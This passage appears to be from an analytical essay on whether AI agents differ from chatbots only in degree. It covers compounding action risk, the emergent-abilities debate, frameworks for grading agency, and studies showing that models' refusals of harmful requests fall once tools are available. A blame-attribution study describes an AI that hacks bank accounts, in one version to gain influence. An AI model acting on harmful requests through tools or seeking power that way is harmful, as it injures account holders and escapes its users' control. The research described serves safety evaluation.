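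Arinaminpathy and McLean also asked whether there would be any warning before a virus crosses the threshold. In their simulations, an animal virus had to mutate several times before it could spread well among people. In the gradual version, its R went from 0 to 0.1, then 0.9, then 2. In the punctuated version, it went from 0 to 0.1, stayed at 0.1 after the next mutation, then jumped to 2. The gradual version produced large outbreaks that burned out, which would have warned health authorities. In one run of the punctuated version, the virus passed from animals to humans 6,173 times before it took hold, and only 0.16 per cent of those outbreaks grew beyond two cases.

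Someone might similarly argue that S1 to S7 have caused no trouble, so S8 won't either. That record is decent evidence if risk rises gradually along the series, but poor evidence if most of the rise comes at one step. The simulations can't show which pattern holds for AI agents, because the researchers chose both patterns themselves.

### One chance in ten thousand

Small steps can also add up to a large difference without any threshold. Suppose that each action an agent takes has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing harm, such as deleting the wrong file, and that the actions are independent of one another. The chance of at least one harmful act in N actions is:

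> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

If each action independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 1 per cent over 100 actions, 9.5 per cent over 1,000 and 63 per cent over 10,000. Runs of 10,000 actions average one harmful act, but some contain two or more and about 37 per cent contain none.

Every action in this example carries the same risk, and no single action turns a safe run into a dangerous one. But a person who accepts a risk of 0.01 per cent may well refuse one of 63 per cent. S8 might take one action to move a meeting, while S10 might take 10,000 in a few months. So even if S10 is as careful as S8, its user has a much better reason to keep backups.

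The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the result depends on the actions being independent. Checking and correction lower the risk. If a reviewer stops nine out of ten harmful acts, the chance that at least one gets through in 10,000 actions falls from 63 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If the reviewer stops 99 out of 100, it falls to about 1 per cent. An agent might also notice and undo its own mistakes, though a payment to the wrong person is harder to undo than a meeting booked in the wrong slot.

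Correlation between errors can raise or lower the chance that a run contains any harm. Suppose that one user in 10,000 gives an instruction that the agent misreads at every step, and that no other user is affected. The average risk per action is still one in 10,000, but the chance that a given user's run contains any harm is only 0.01 per cent, whatever its length. In a run of 10,000 actions, the unlucky user suffers 10,000 harmful acts. If instead every run of 10,000 actions contains exactly one harmful act, at an unpredictable point, the average risk per action is the same, but the chance of some harm in a run is 100 per cent. The average number of harmful acts per run is one in all these cases, so correlation affects how the harm is spread but not how much to expect.

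Correlation between mistakes also matters across users. Ten thousand people working independently will make mistakes on different days and in different ways, whereas ten thousand copies of one model may all misread the same badly worded web page on the same morning. A second model that reviews the first one's actions may misread the page too, and would then catch fewer mistakes than tests on other kinds of error suggest.

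A clean record is less reassuring than people might expect. Arinaminpathy and McLean treat each time a virus passes from animals to humans as a coin toss, where heads means that the virus takes hold. No number of tails proves that heads is impossible. Similarly, an agent that does harm in 0.7 per cent of runs has about an even chance of completing 100 test runs without doing harm, but it would do harm in about 70 of its first 10,000 runs after release.

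### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim of a threshold effect in AI concerns the size of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did clearly better than chance. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion.

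Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Many tests gave a point only for an exactly right answer. As an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains, an answer wrong by one digit therefore scored no better than one wrong by a billion digits.

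To see how this can produce a jump, suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p. A token is the unit that a language model predicts, such as a short word or a digit. If an answer is L tokens long and the tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect 5-token answer | Chance of a perfect 10-token answer |
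|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises almost evenly, while the right-hand column stays near zero for several rows and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, a model in either of the first two rows would probably get no 10-token answers right, so the graph would be flat at zero across those rows.

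Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four OpenAI models of different sizes. When they re-marked the models' answers to some arithmetic problems by counting the wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. When they went back to exact marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They produced new jumps in image-processing models by choosing a harsh way to mark them. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens aren't independent, so p^L is only an approximation.

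Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact marking might make many small gains look like a leap, and they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks one option instead of writing a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' account also covers multiple choice, because a model choosing between two options goes from wrong to right when the probability it gives the right one rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

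Later research has not settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain value, whether or not the scoring is all-or-nothing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring but reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements taken inside small models. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci conclude that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. They add that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and prefer to ask whether a compact mechanism inside the model explains the ability. Researchers have not yet checked this for most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues listed.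 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues criticize the claim that abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably. They don't show that small and large models are much the same. In the table, a model in the top row gets one 10-token answer in a thousand right and a model in the bottom row gets nine in ten, which is a large difference even though the improvement between them is gradual. All-or-nothing marking is also sometimes fair, because one wrong digit in a supplier's account number can stop an agent's payment from reaching the supplier.

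Neither side supports the continuum argument. If the jumps are real, small increases in size sometimes produce threshold effects. Small increases still add up to a large difference even if the jumps are artefacts of scoring. The argument would work only if larger models were hardly any better than small ones, which neither side believes.

The formula p^L also applies to an agent's steps, if a job succeeds only when every step does. An agent that is 90 per cent reliable at each step would complete a 100-step job about 0.003 per cent of the time, while one that is 99 per cent reliable would complete it about 37 per cent of the time. An agent that corrected its own mistakes would do better. Steady improvement in the model could therefore turn a product that users find useless into one worth trying.

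### Three questions for an appeal to gradualness

People often have good reason to point out that a difference is gradual. Three questions help to tell when the point counts against a distinction:

- What conclusion does the distinction support?
- Does the property behind that conclusion differ much between the clear cases?
- Does the conclusion need a sharp line?

Suppose a manager wants to put a spending limit on a system like S10, and a colleague objects that S10 is only a chatbot with more features and that nobody puts spending limits on chatbots. The objection fails because the manager's conclusion is about spending, so the relevant property is how much money a system can spend before a person notices. S0 can spend nothing, while S10 might be able to spend everything in the account. The manager also doesn't need to know where chatbots end and agents begin, because she can set a different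 limit for each system.

Now suppose the manager says that staff must check the facts in anything an agent writes but can trust what a chatbot writes. The relevant property is how often the system gets facts wrong. S0 and S10 may run on the same model, and S10 can look things up, so S0 probably needs more checking. The colleague would be right to object this time, but he can make his point by comparing S0 with S10 directly, without the nine systems in between.

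These questions won't settle every dispute. "Much" is vague, so two people can agree on all the facts about S10 and still disagree about whether 63 per cent is a lot. They can also disagree about which property a conclusion depends on. But both disagreements are about the systems and what people want from them, and pointing out that the series has no gaps doesn't help resolve either.

Whether someone needs a sharp line can depend on the work they are doing. *Mortimer Adler lectures; The continuity of nature, part 2* discusses Darwin's remark that, in the gradual series of forms from an ape-like creature to modern humans, it would be impossible to fix the point at which the word "man" should begin to apply, and that this mattered very little. Adler replied that it mattered little to Darwin because he had no fossils to classify, whereas later anthropologists had to assign each skull to one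 family or another.

Darwin's conclusion that humans and apes share an ancestor doesn't require a sharp line between the two. A museum that has to label a skull "human" or "not human" does need such a line, and the gradual series makes it hard to draw. The curators might adopt a convention or add a third label for doubtful cases. Their difficulty in classifying the skull is no reason to doubt that Darwin was human.

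## Whether agency is a single scale

People who say that agents differ from chatbots only in degree imply that both have some amount of the same thing, as two baths both have a temperature. If two baths aren't equally hot, one is hotter. If agency is like temperature, anyone who knows enough about two systems can say which has more of it.

In the series S0 to S10, S7 obviously comes after S4 because the series was built so that each system can do everything the earlier ones can. This order makes agency look like a single scale. But by the same rule, a penknife, a toolbox containing the penknife and a workshop containing the toolbox also form a series, and that doesn't tell us whether a sewing machine comes before or after the toolbox. A fairer test is to compare systems that weren't designed to form a series.

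### Four properties of agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws four properties from seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and grades each property from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it in levels adapted from those engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system can act only as its user dictates. At level 2, it can do a range of tasks, but the user has to be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4, it works alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5, it works alone in all circumstances.

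Efficacy is the capacity to affect the surroundings. It depends on how much a system can change and on where it operates, which can be a simulation, the physical world, or a "mediated" environment, where people have to act on what the system produces. A financial program that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Limited powers in the physical world and moderate powers in a mediated environment both score 3, so even this one property combines two things that can vary separately. An agent that emails a supplier by itself is also hard to place, because the email isn't a simulation, no person has to send it for the agent, and the agent hasn't touched a physical object.

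Goal complexity is how difficult a goal the system can pursue. A system at level 1 can pursue a single goal directly, one at level 3 can break a goal into subgoals, and one at level 4 can balance and order many subgoals that may themselves be difficult. A system at level 5 can also generate its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do, from a single game at level 1 to everything a human mind can do at level 5.

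Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rated four systems, including AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go) and the Waymo car (a self-driving taxi).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and both language models are now old. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 because its answers influence what people think and decide, although it can do nothing online by itself.

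### Systems that nobody can rank

A system can safely be called more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. By this test, Claude with tools is more agentic than both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car is more agentic than AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one property. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on everything else. The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. It also scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, but Claude can do many more kinds of task.

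Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the scores, and doing so wouldn't settle which system is the most agentic. If every dimension counts equally, the totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for the car. If generality counts twice, Claude and the car tie on 16, and if it counts three times, Claude leads by 19 to 18. The ratings don't determine how much generality should count. They are also only ranks, so a step from 1 to 2 may be much bigger or smaller than a step from 3 to 4.

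A pedestrian and an office manager could reasonably weigh the dimensions of agency differently. The pedestrian cares what the car can do to her without anyone stopping it, while the manager cares how many office tasks a system could take over. They could therefore disagree about whether the car or Claude is "more agentic" without either being mistaken about the two systems.

Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four properties, so it ranks higher whatever weights the properties get. Chatbots and agents can therefore be compared without a single scale. But "only a matter of degree" is incomplete until the speaker names a property, because the two systems have the same score for generality and different scores for efficacy. Someone can reassure people by citing generality or worry them by citing efficacy while describing the same two products.

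### More agency with less autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count autonomy as one part of agency. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang separate the two in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover software. Autonomy is the extent to which the developer designed the agent to work without user involvement. Giving an agent another tool increases its agency, and making it ask for approval reduces its autonomy.

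They give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs constantly in the background of an application and does many sums without supervision, so it has little agency but a lot of autonomy. Another agent has many tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

The two definitions give different answers about whether S8 has more agency than S6, although what each system does is not in dispute. Both can send the same emails and move the same meetings, but S6 has to ask first. On Feng's definition, S8 is more autonomous but has no more agency, while on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's it is more agentic because autonomy is part of being agentic.

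A developer can also change agency and autonomy at once. Suppose a company gives its assistant the power to make payments and, in the same update, makes it ask before sending any email. The assistant has gained agency and lost autonomy, so there is no good answer to whether it has moved up or down the series. The always-on products from the first section are hard to place for the same reason.

### Which of the ten steps are gradual

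A step is gradual if there could be a system halfway between its two ends. Some of the ten steps are like that and some aren't:

| Step | What changes | Could there be something in between? |
|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1 | The system gets a tool | No, it has one or it doesn't |
| S1 to S2 | The model decides when to search | Not for any one search |
| S2 to S3 | It can run code in a sealed environment | Yes, the seal can be tighter or looser |
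| S3 to S4 | It can read the user's files | Yes, one folder or fifty |
| S4 to S5 | It drafts changes | Yes, a draft can be rough or ready to send |
| S5 to S6 | It carries out the changes itself | Not for any one change |
| S6 to S7 | One approval covers several changes | Yes, two changes or forty |
| S7 to S8 | It no longer needs approval first | Not for any one change |
| S8 to S9 | It works longer and directs other agents | Yes, hours or weeks, one helper or twenty |
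| S9 to S10 | It starts work unasked | Not for any one job |

A question can have a yes-or-no answer for each action and still be a matter of degree over many actions. Either the user asked for a particular search or the model initiated it, but over a month the model might have initiated 3 per cent of the searches or 90 per cent. Likewise, a person either sent a particular email or didn't, though the share of emails sent by people can vary gradually.

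The step from S5 to S6 is the clearest break, because it usually depends on a permission. The calendar software either accepts changes from the system or rejects them. A developer could also build S5 by giving the system that permission and instructing it only to write drafts. The two versions of S5 would usually behave the same, but if the model misread its instructions, only the version with the permission could move a meeting.

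The step from S7 to S8 is less sharp than it looks in the table. A system might show the user its list of changes and go ahead in ten minutes unless she objects. It doesn't need approval, so it belongs with S8, but a user at her desk has as much chance to refuse as she would at S7. The developer could make the delay a day, a minute or a second, so the user's chance to object is a matter of degree, even though whether silence lets the changes go ahead is a yes-or-no question.

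A clean break isn't always important. Going from S0 to S1 is a clean break even if the only tool is a weather forecast. Going from S8 to S9 is gradual, but the agent may end up taking thousands of unchecked actions, and their small risks add up.

Some programs also don't fit anywhere in the series from S0 to S10. One example is a program that runs every Friday, reads the week's timesheets, has a language model write a covering note for each client, and sends the invoices. It is like S8 in that nobody approves the invoices before they go out, but like S0 in that the model's output has no effect on which step the program takes next.

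### Workflows and agents

In a December 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic's Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call systems like the invoice program workflows, because code written in advance decides the order of the steps. In an agent, the model directs its own process and its use of tools. They call both kinds "agentic systems" but use "agent" only for the second. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, welcomed the definition because, he complained, most people who talk about agents assume that everyone else shares theirs.

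This distinction is architectural, so an engineer can look for it in the code. The invoice program is easy to classify, and so is an agent that picks its own tools until it finishes the job. But many real systems combine the two designs, as Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* points out. OpenAI's agent-building kit, for example, lets developers set the order of the steps in code or leave it to the model.

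Suppose a shop uses a program in which a model sorts each customer email into refunds, complaints or everything else, and code does the rest. The model chooses the next step, but only once per email and from three options, so the program is close to a workflow.

Suppose the model gets a customer's long, muddled complaint, splits it into whatever subtasks seem sensible, hands each to another copy of the model and combines the results. Developers call this pattern "orchestrator-workers". *Workflow vs. Agent*, a summary of Anthropic's guide by the software vendor Zapvol, lists it separately from the autonomous agent, even though the model chooses the subtasks while the program is running. The code allows only one round of splitting. If the developer lets the model look at the results and split the job again, repeatedly, the system becomes a loop, and most people would call it an agent.

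The boundary is vague, and Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, reads the guide as describing a gradient of autonomy. He is probably right, but the clear cases are far apart. The email sorter can take three paths. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps can take 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, before counting what it types into each tool. A developer can try all of the sorter's paths in a morning, but nobody is going to try all of the agent's.

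This makes the distinction between workflows and agents useful for judging whether testing can cover everything a system might do, but much less useful for judging how much harm the system could cause. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents which merely execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. That seems right if the concern is unexpected behavior. But if somebody types the wrong bank details into the invoice program, it will send them to every client. An agent that solves puzzles in a sealed environment can't harm anyone, even though it chooses every step it takes.

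### Seven capacities and clusters

Four properties may be too few. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities, which a system can have to varying degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do;
- having goals and directing resources towards them;
- expecting some actions to turn out better than others;
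- choosing and starting an action on that basis;
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring progress;
- learning when results differ from expectations;
- autonomy, which is exercising the other six without outside control.

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, think of each agent as a point in a space with a dimension for each capacity. They say that a motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form of agency, and that above that level it is hard to put agents on a single scale. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to attach itself, whereas a grain of sand may follow the same path only because the current is pushing it. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts up when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents,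 as long as people remember how limited they are.

Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only react to prompts, and that "we can hardly speak of intelligent agency" in a system limited to seeking and processing information. They contrast this with an agent that, when asked to buy a cinema ticket, checks the showings and reviews, considers what its user has liked before and buys one, without being told to take each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 middling scores on everything they rated. The two pairs of researchers judge much the same chatbot differently because Chai and Railton put more weight on whether a system initiates actions.

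The capacities depend on one another, so some regions of the space are empty. Expectation combines representation with goals, and autonomy requires other capacities to exercise, so a system can't score highly on autonomy and zero on the rest. This dependence may be one reason why agency can look like a single scale. The capacities tend to rise together, as height and weight do in children, but they are still distinct.

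Chai and Railton also suggest that types of agent might correspond to clusters in the space. This is a reasonable way to keep the words "chatbot" and "agent" without a single scale or a sharp line, since most systems might fall in one cluster or another, with a few in between. But they don't plot any actual systems, so this is only a suggestion. Companies can also build systems that fall between clusters if they expect them to sell, so a gap that exists this year may be gone next year.

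### Whether talking is enough

Some philosophers hold that agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions, or even consciousness, which would rule out a sponge larva. Symons and AbuMusab call these "threshold" accounts and reject them. They defend a minimal account of agency that has several dimensions, considers context and doesn't presume that an agent has its own intentions. They worry that standards modelled on adult humans would exclude children.

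AbuMusab argues in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that being able to hold a conversation is enough to make a chatbot a social agent. By this he means an agent that can take part in human social life, which an industrial robot arm can't. To count as a conversationalist, a chatbot has to give coherent and relevant replies, keep this up for a reasonable time when the conversation takes an unexpected turn, and succeed more than half the time at a minimum. He suspects that a success rate of about 70 per cent is acceptable. A customer-service bot that offers a menu of buttons doesn't qualify.

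As evidence, AbuMusab cites a test of whether language models can identify what a speaker implies. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party and she says that she has to babysit, she means no. GPT-4 got 84 per cent of such cases right, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for people. He takes no position on whether GPT-4 has beliefs about Jane, but he thinks it can manage the conversation either way.

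If he is right, S0 already has a kind of agency that the Waymo car lacks, so the order of the two reverses on yet another dimension. But his paper won't persuade anyone who doubts that chatbots are agents, because he assumes they are, as he says at the outset, and argues only about which kind.

AbuMusab also appeals to gradualness. He says that agency and social agency probably developed gradually over a very long time, so it is unreasonable to hold them to the demanding standards of the threshold accounts. This is his weakest step, because a trait's slow development shows that there were intermediate cases but not which of them count as having the trait. Flight presumably developed gradually too, and an animal that can glide for a few metres still can't cross an ocean. He doesn't commit the continuum fallacy, because he never says that chatbots are as social as people. He says that their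 conversation is deficient compared with ours but good enough. His 70 per cent is also a rough threshold, which isn't a flaw.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, think agency is something people attribute to others in particular social situations, not a property that a system has, whether along one dimension or seven. They therefore think all these attempts to grade agency start from a mistaken assumption. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for uncritically adopting AI researchers' assumptions, and Symons and AbuMusab for still treating agency as something that an individual has.

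Part of the evidence is that people disagree about what counts as an agent. In one experiment, some participants treated ChatGPT as an agent and others didn't. Some languages, such as Samoan, can mark grammatically whether a speaker regards somebody as the active party, which gives anthropologists a record of who counts as an agent and to whom.

The other part concerns accountability. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, Timaite and Castelle say that agency involves being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having duties to others, as well as being able to control one's behaviour. They checked six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control, but none mentioned praise, blame or rights, and only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included duties. They suggest that people who use AI agents today ask whether they would blame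 the agent if it failed, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. They also point out that if the public believes a product is an agent, the company that made it may find it easier to let the product take the blame.

If Timaite and Castelle are right, agency doesn't come in degrees, so agents and chatbots can't differ only in their degree of agency, and chatbots can't be getting "more agentic". On their view, one person could rightly treat S0 as an agent while another rightly treats S10 as a tool, and a change in the law could change the status of both without any change to the software.

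But the supplier gets S10's email whether or not anyone calls S10 an agent. Timaite and Castelle don't deny this, and they describe language models with tools as able to affect external reality directly. Someone who accepts their view can't use the word "agency" for what S10 has and S0 lacks, but can still talk about permissions, approvals and emails. So a good part of the dispute is about how to use the word. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for what a system can do, while Timaite and Castelle reserve it for how people hold one another to account. But Timaite and Castelle's point about accountability is also substantive, because giving S10 more tools would not make it answerable to anyone, and a high efficacy score might lead people to think it is.

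### Who robbed the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. The participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of some bank accounts. They then rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

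One of the studies varied the AI's agency. In the low-agency story, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. In the medium-agency story, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. In the high-agency story, the AI decides for itself that it wants more influence, works out that money would help, and hacks the accounts. Each participant read one story. The average ratings were:

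| | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as cause | 62.2 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| User as cause | 82.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Blame for AI | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Blame for user | 86.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |

Between the low and medium stories, the AI and the user swap places in participants' judgments of who did more to cause the losses. Those judgments hardly change between the medium and high stories. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference there in how far participants thought the AI had caused the losses, even though the AI in the high-agency story has substantially more autonomy, choosing its own goal as well as its method. Participants seem to have cared about who thought of the hacking and not much about who thought of making money.

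These results come from three groups of a little over fifty people each. (The paper reports 159 recruits, but the groups add up to 162.) It is also hard to tell why the ratings changed, because the low and medium stories differ in how guilty the user is as well as in how free the AI is. One user orders a crime and the other asks for money, which probably explains some of the shift in blame. Across the three stories, the AI differs only in autonomy and can always break into a bank, so the study compares agents with one another and provides little evidence about chatbots.

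In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, having the AI give the instructions and the person do the hacking. When the AI said only to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person at about 92 as a cause and the AI below 30. With the original roles, an AI that made the same choice had scored 79.5. When the instructions included the hacking, participants saw the human as the main cause whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

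Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had either skipped the safety tests or ignored the results. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of roughly 80. Their ratings of the AI barely changed, and their ratings of the user fell. In the last study, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the model 69 and the tool 78. The user's rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both versions.

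That last result fits Timaite and Castelle's view fairly well, because the user's share of responsibility depended on how the story described everyone else. But Timaite and Castelle also thought it might seem strange to blame an AI agent, and these participants blamed one quite readily, more than they blamed the person who had set it going. They gave the AI 73.7 out of 100 for blame, though that is easy to do in a questionnaire, and the people whose accounts it had emptied would still have to get their money back from someone else.

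## The argument that an agent is only a chatbot with tools

Suppose an office has used a chatbot for two years without trouble, and the supplier now offers an agent built on the same model. A cautious colleague wants a trial period and a limit on what the agent may send. Somebody replies that the agent is only the chatbot with some tools attached. Written out, the reply is:

The argument has three premises: the agent runs on the same model as the chatbot, each addition that turned the chatbot into the agent was small, and the chatbot is acceptable without special precautions. The conclusion is that the agent is also acceptable without special precautions.

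This is the downward use of the argument from the series. The wording is a reconstruction, not a quotation. Its first premise is often true. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) point out in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* that developers of many scientific agents leave the language model unchanged and alter only the instructions, tools and software around it. The third premise seems fair too, since the office has had two uneventful years.

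But the office had two reasons to accept the chatbot. The model usually refused harmful requests, and a person read every answer before anyone acted on it. S8 removes the second safeguard by design, because the system acts first and reports afterwards. Whether the model still usually refuses harmful requests at S8, as it did at S0, is a factual question, and the small size of the additions doesn't settle it.

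### Continuity without the conclusion

Several positions resemble the downward argument but don't make its mistake. A programmer who says that an agent is a language model running tools in a loop is describing how agents work. Someone who prefers to call systems more or less "agentic" rather than argue about which are true agents is recommending a vocabulary. Someone who expects ordinary law and engineering to cope with agents, as they did with electricity, is making a forecast about institutions, and could still think agents are far more dangerous than chatbots. These people make the mistake only if they conclude from this that S10 needs no more care than S0.

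In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) takes the opposite view, that agents "differ markedly" from language models. He compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This raises questions about which websites the agent may use, when it must ask the user first, whether it may hand some of the work to other agents, and who is liable if somebody gets hurt. Given the same instruction, S0 would produce a business plan, and the user would settle those questions herself by acting on the plan or ignoring it.

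Kolt nevertheless wants to govern agents partly with the common-law rules for people who act on behalf of others. He thinks the fit is imperfect because those rules rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. A person can therefore see a marked difference between chatbots and agents and still prefer existing rules, so that preference is not evidence of the continuum fallacy.

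People can also rely on the downward argument without stating it. A company that tests a model's refusals in chat and then connects it to customers' accounts without retesting it is assuming that the model's safety carries over. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers overwhelmingly train and test refusals on text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite in *Mind the GAP* a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that found none scoring a model's refusals and tool calls together.

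### Adding the tools one step at a time

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came close to building the first few steps of the series in a laboratory. They gave eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of tasks for testing agents. They kept the wording of each request the same and changed the surrounding instructions and the available tools in stages.

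In the first setting the model had no tools and had to answer in text, like S0. The second added instructions that encouraged tool use but still provided no tools. In the third the model could see the tools it would need, but the researchers told it to answer in prose anyway. In the fourth they told it to carry out the request. The table gives the share of requests that each of four of the eight models refused.

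| Model | Chat, no tools | Encouraged to use tools, but has none | Tools in view, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Refusals fell in all eight models between the first setting and the last, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. The steps were very uneven. Telling a model to behave like an agent made little difference, and somebody who had judged the additions one at a time would have been reassured at that point. Then the tools came into view and refusals dropped, even though the model was still under instructions only to talk. (In a variant of the third setting, with less insistent instructions about using tools, the drop was smaller but still happened in every model.)

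As chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B each refuse about 94 per cent of the requests. With tools, one refuses 10 per cent and the other 78 per cent. A buyer who had compared them only in chat could not have told which one to use as an agent.

The researchers could also tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, both with and without tools, and tools reduced the accuracy only modestly. So the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests, but with tools the models refused only when that signal was stronger. The downward argument is correct that both systems contain the same model, but that model's threshold for refusing can differ between them.

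The exact figures warrant caution. The researchers had a second model judge the text answers, but in the settings with tools they checked whether the model had called the relevant tools, so the two ends of each row don't measure quite the same thing. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and tested none of the large commercial models that most people use.

### Refusals that did not survive the tools

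Gupta and colleagues asked, more narrowly, how many of the harmful requests that a model refuses in chat lead to a forbidden action once the model has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools, and gave them to five open-weight models. They used simple rules to check each tool call for forbidden features, such as a request for protected data or a missing approval. They did not execute the calls, so no account or patient record was at risk.

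| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools | Forbidden call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column is the researchers' main result, and it is a little unfair to agents. It includes only requests that the chatbot handled well, so it can show where behaviour was worse with tools but not where it was better. The middle columns give a more mixed picture. Qwen failed to refuse a quarter of all requests in chat and made forbidden calls on more than half of all requests with tools, which is plainly worse. Command R failed to refuse a third of all requests in chat but made forbidden calls on only 11 per cent with tools.

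Command R's record is less impressive than it looks because its safety came from rarely calling tools. It called a tool on just 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. Failures in text and failures in tool calls aren't equivalent either, because writing a bad paragraph about moving someone's money does less damage than moving it.

The researchers admit that they changed two things at once. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts named particular ones, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The system prompt also mattered a good deal. When it included explicit safety reminders, the figure in the last column was 3 per cent for Gemma and 39 per cent for Qwen, compared with 25 and 63 per cent under neutral instructions.

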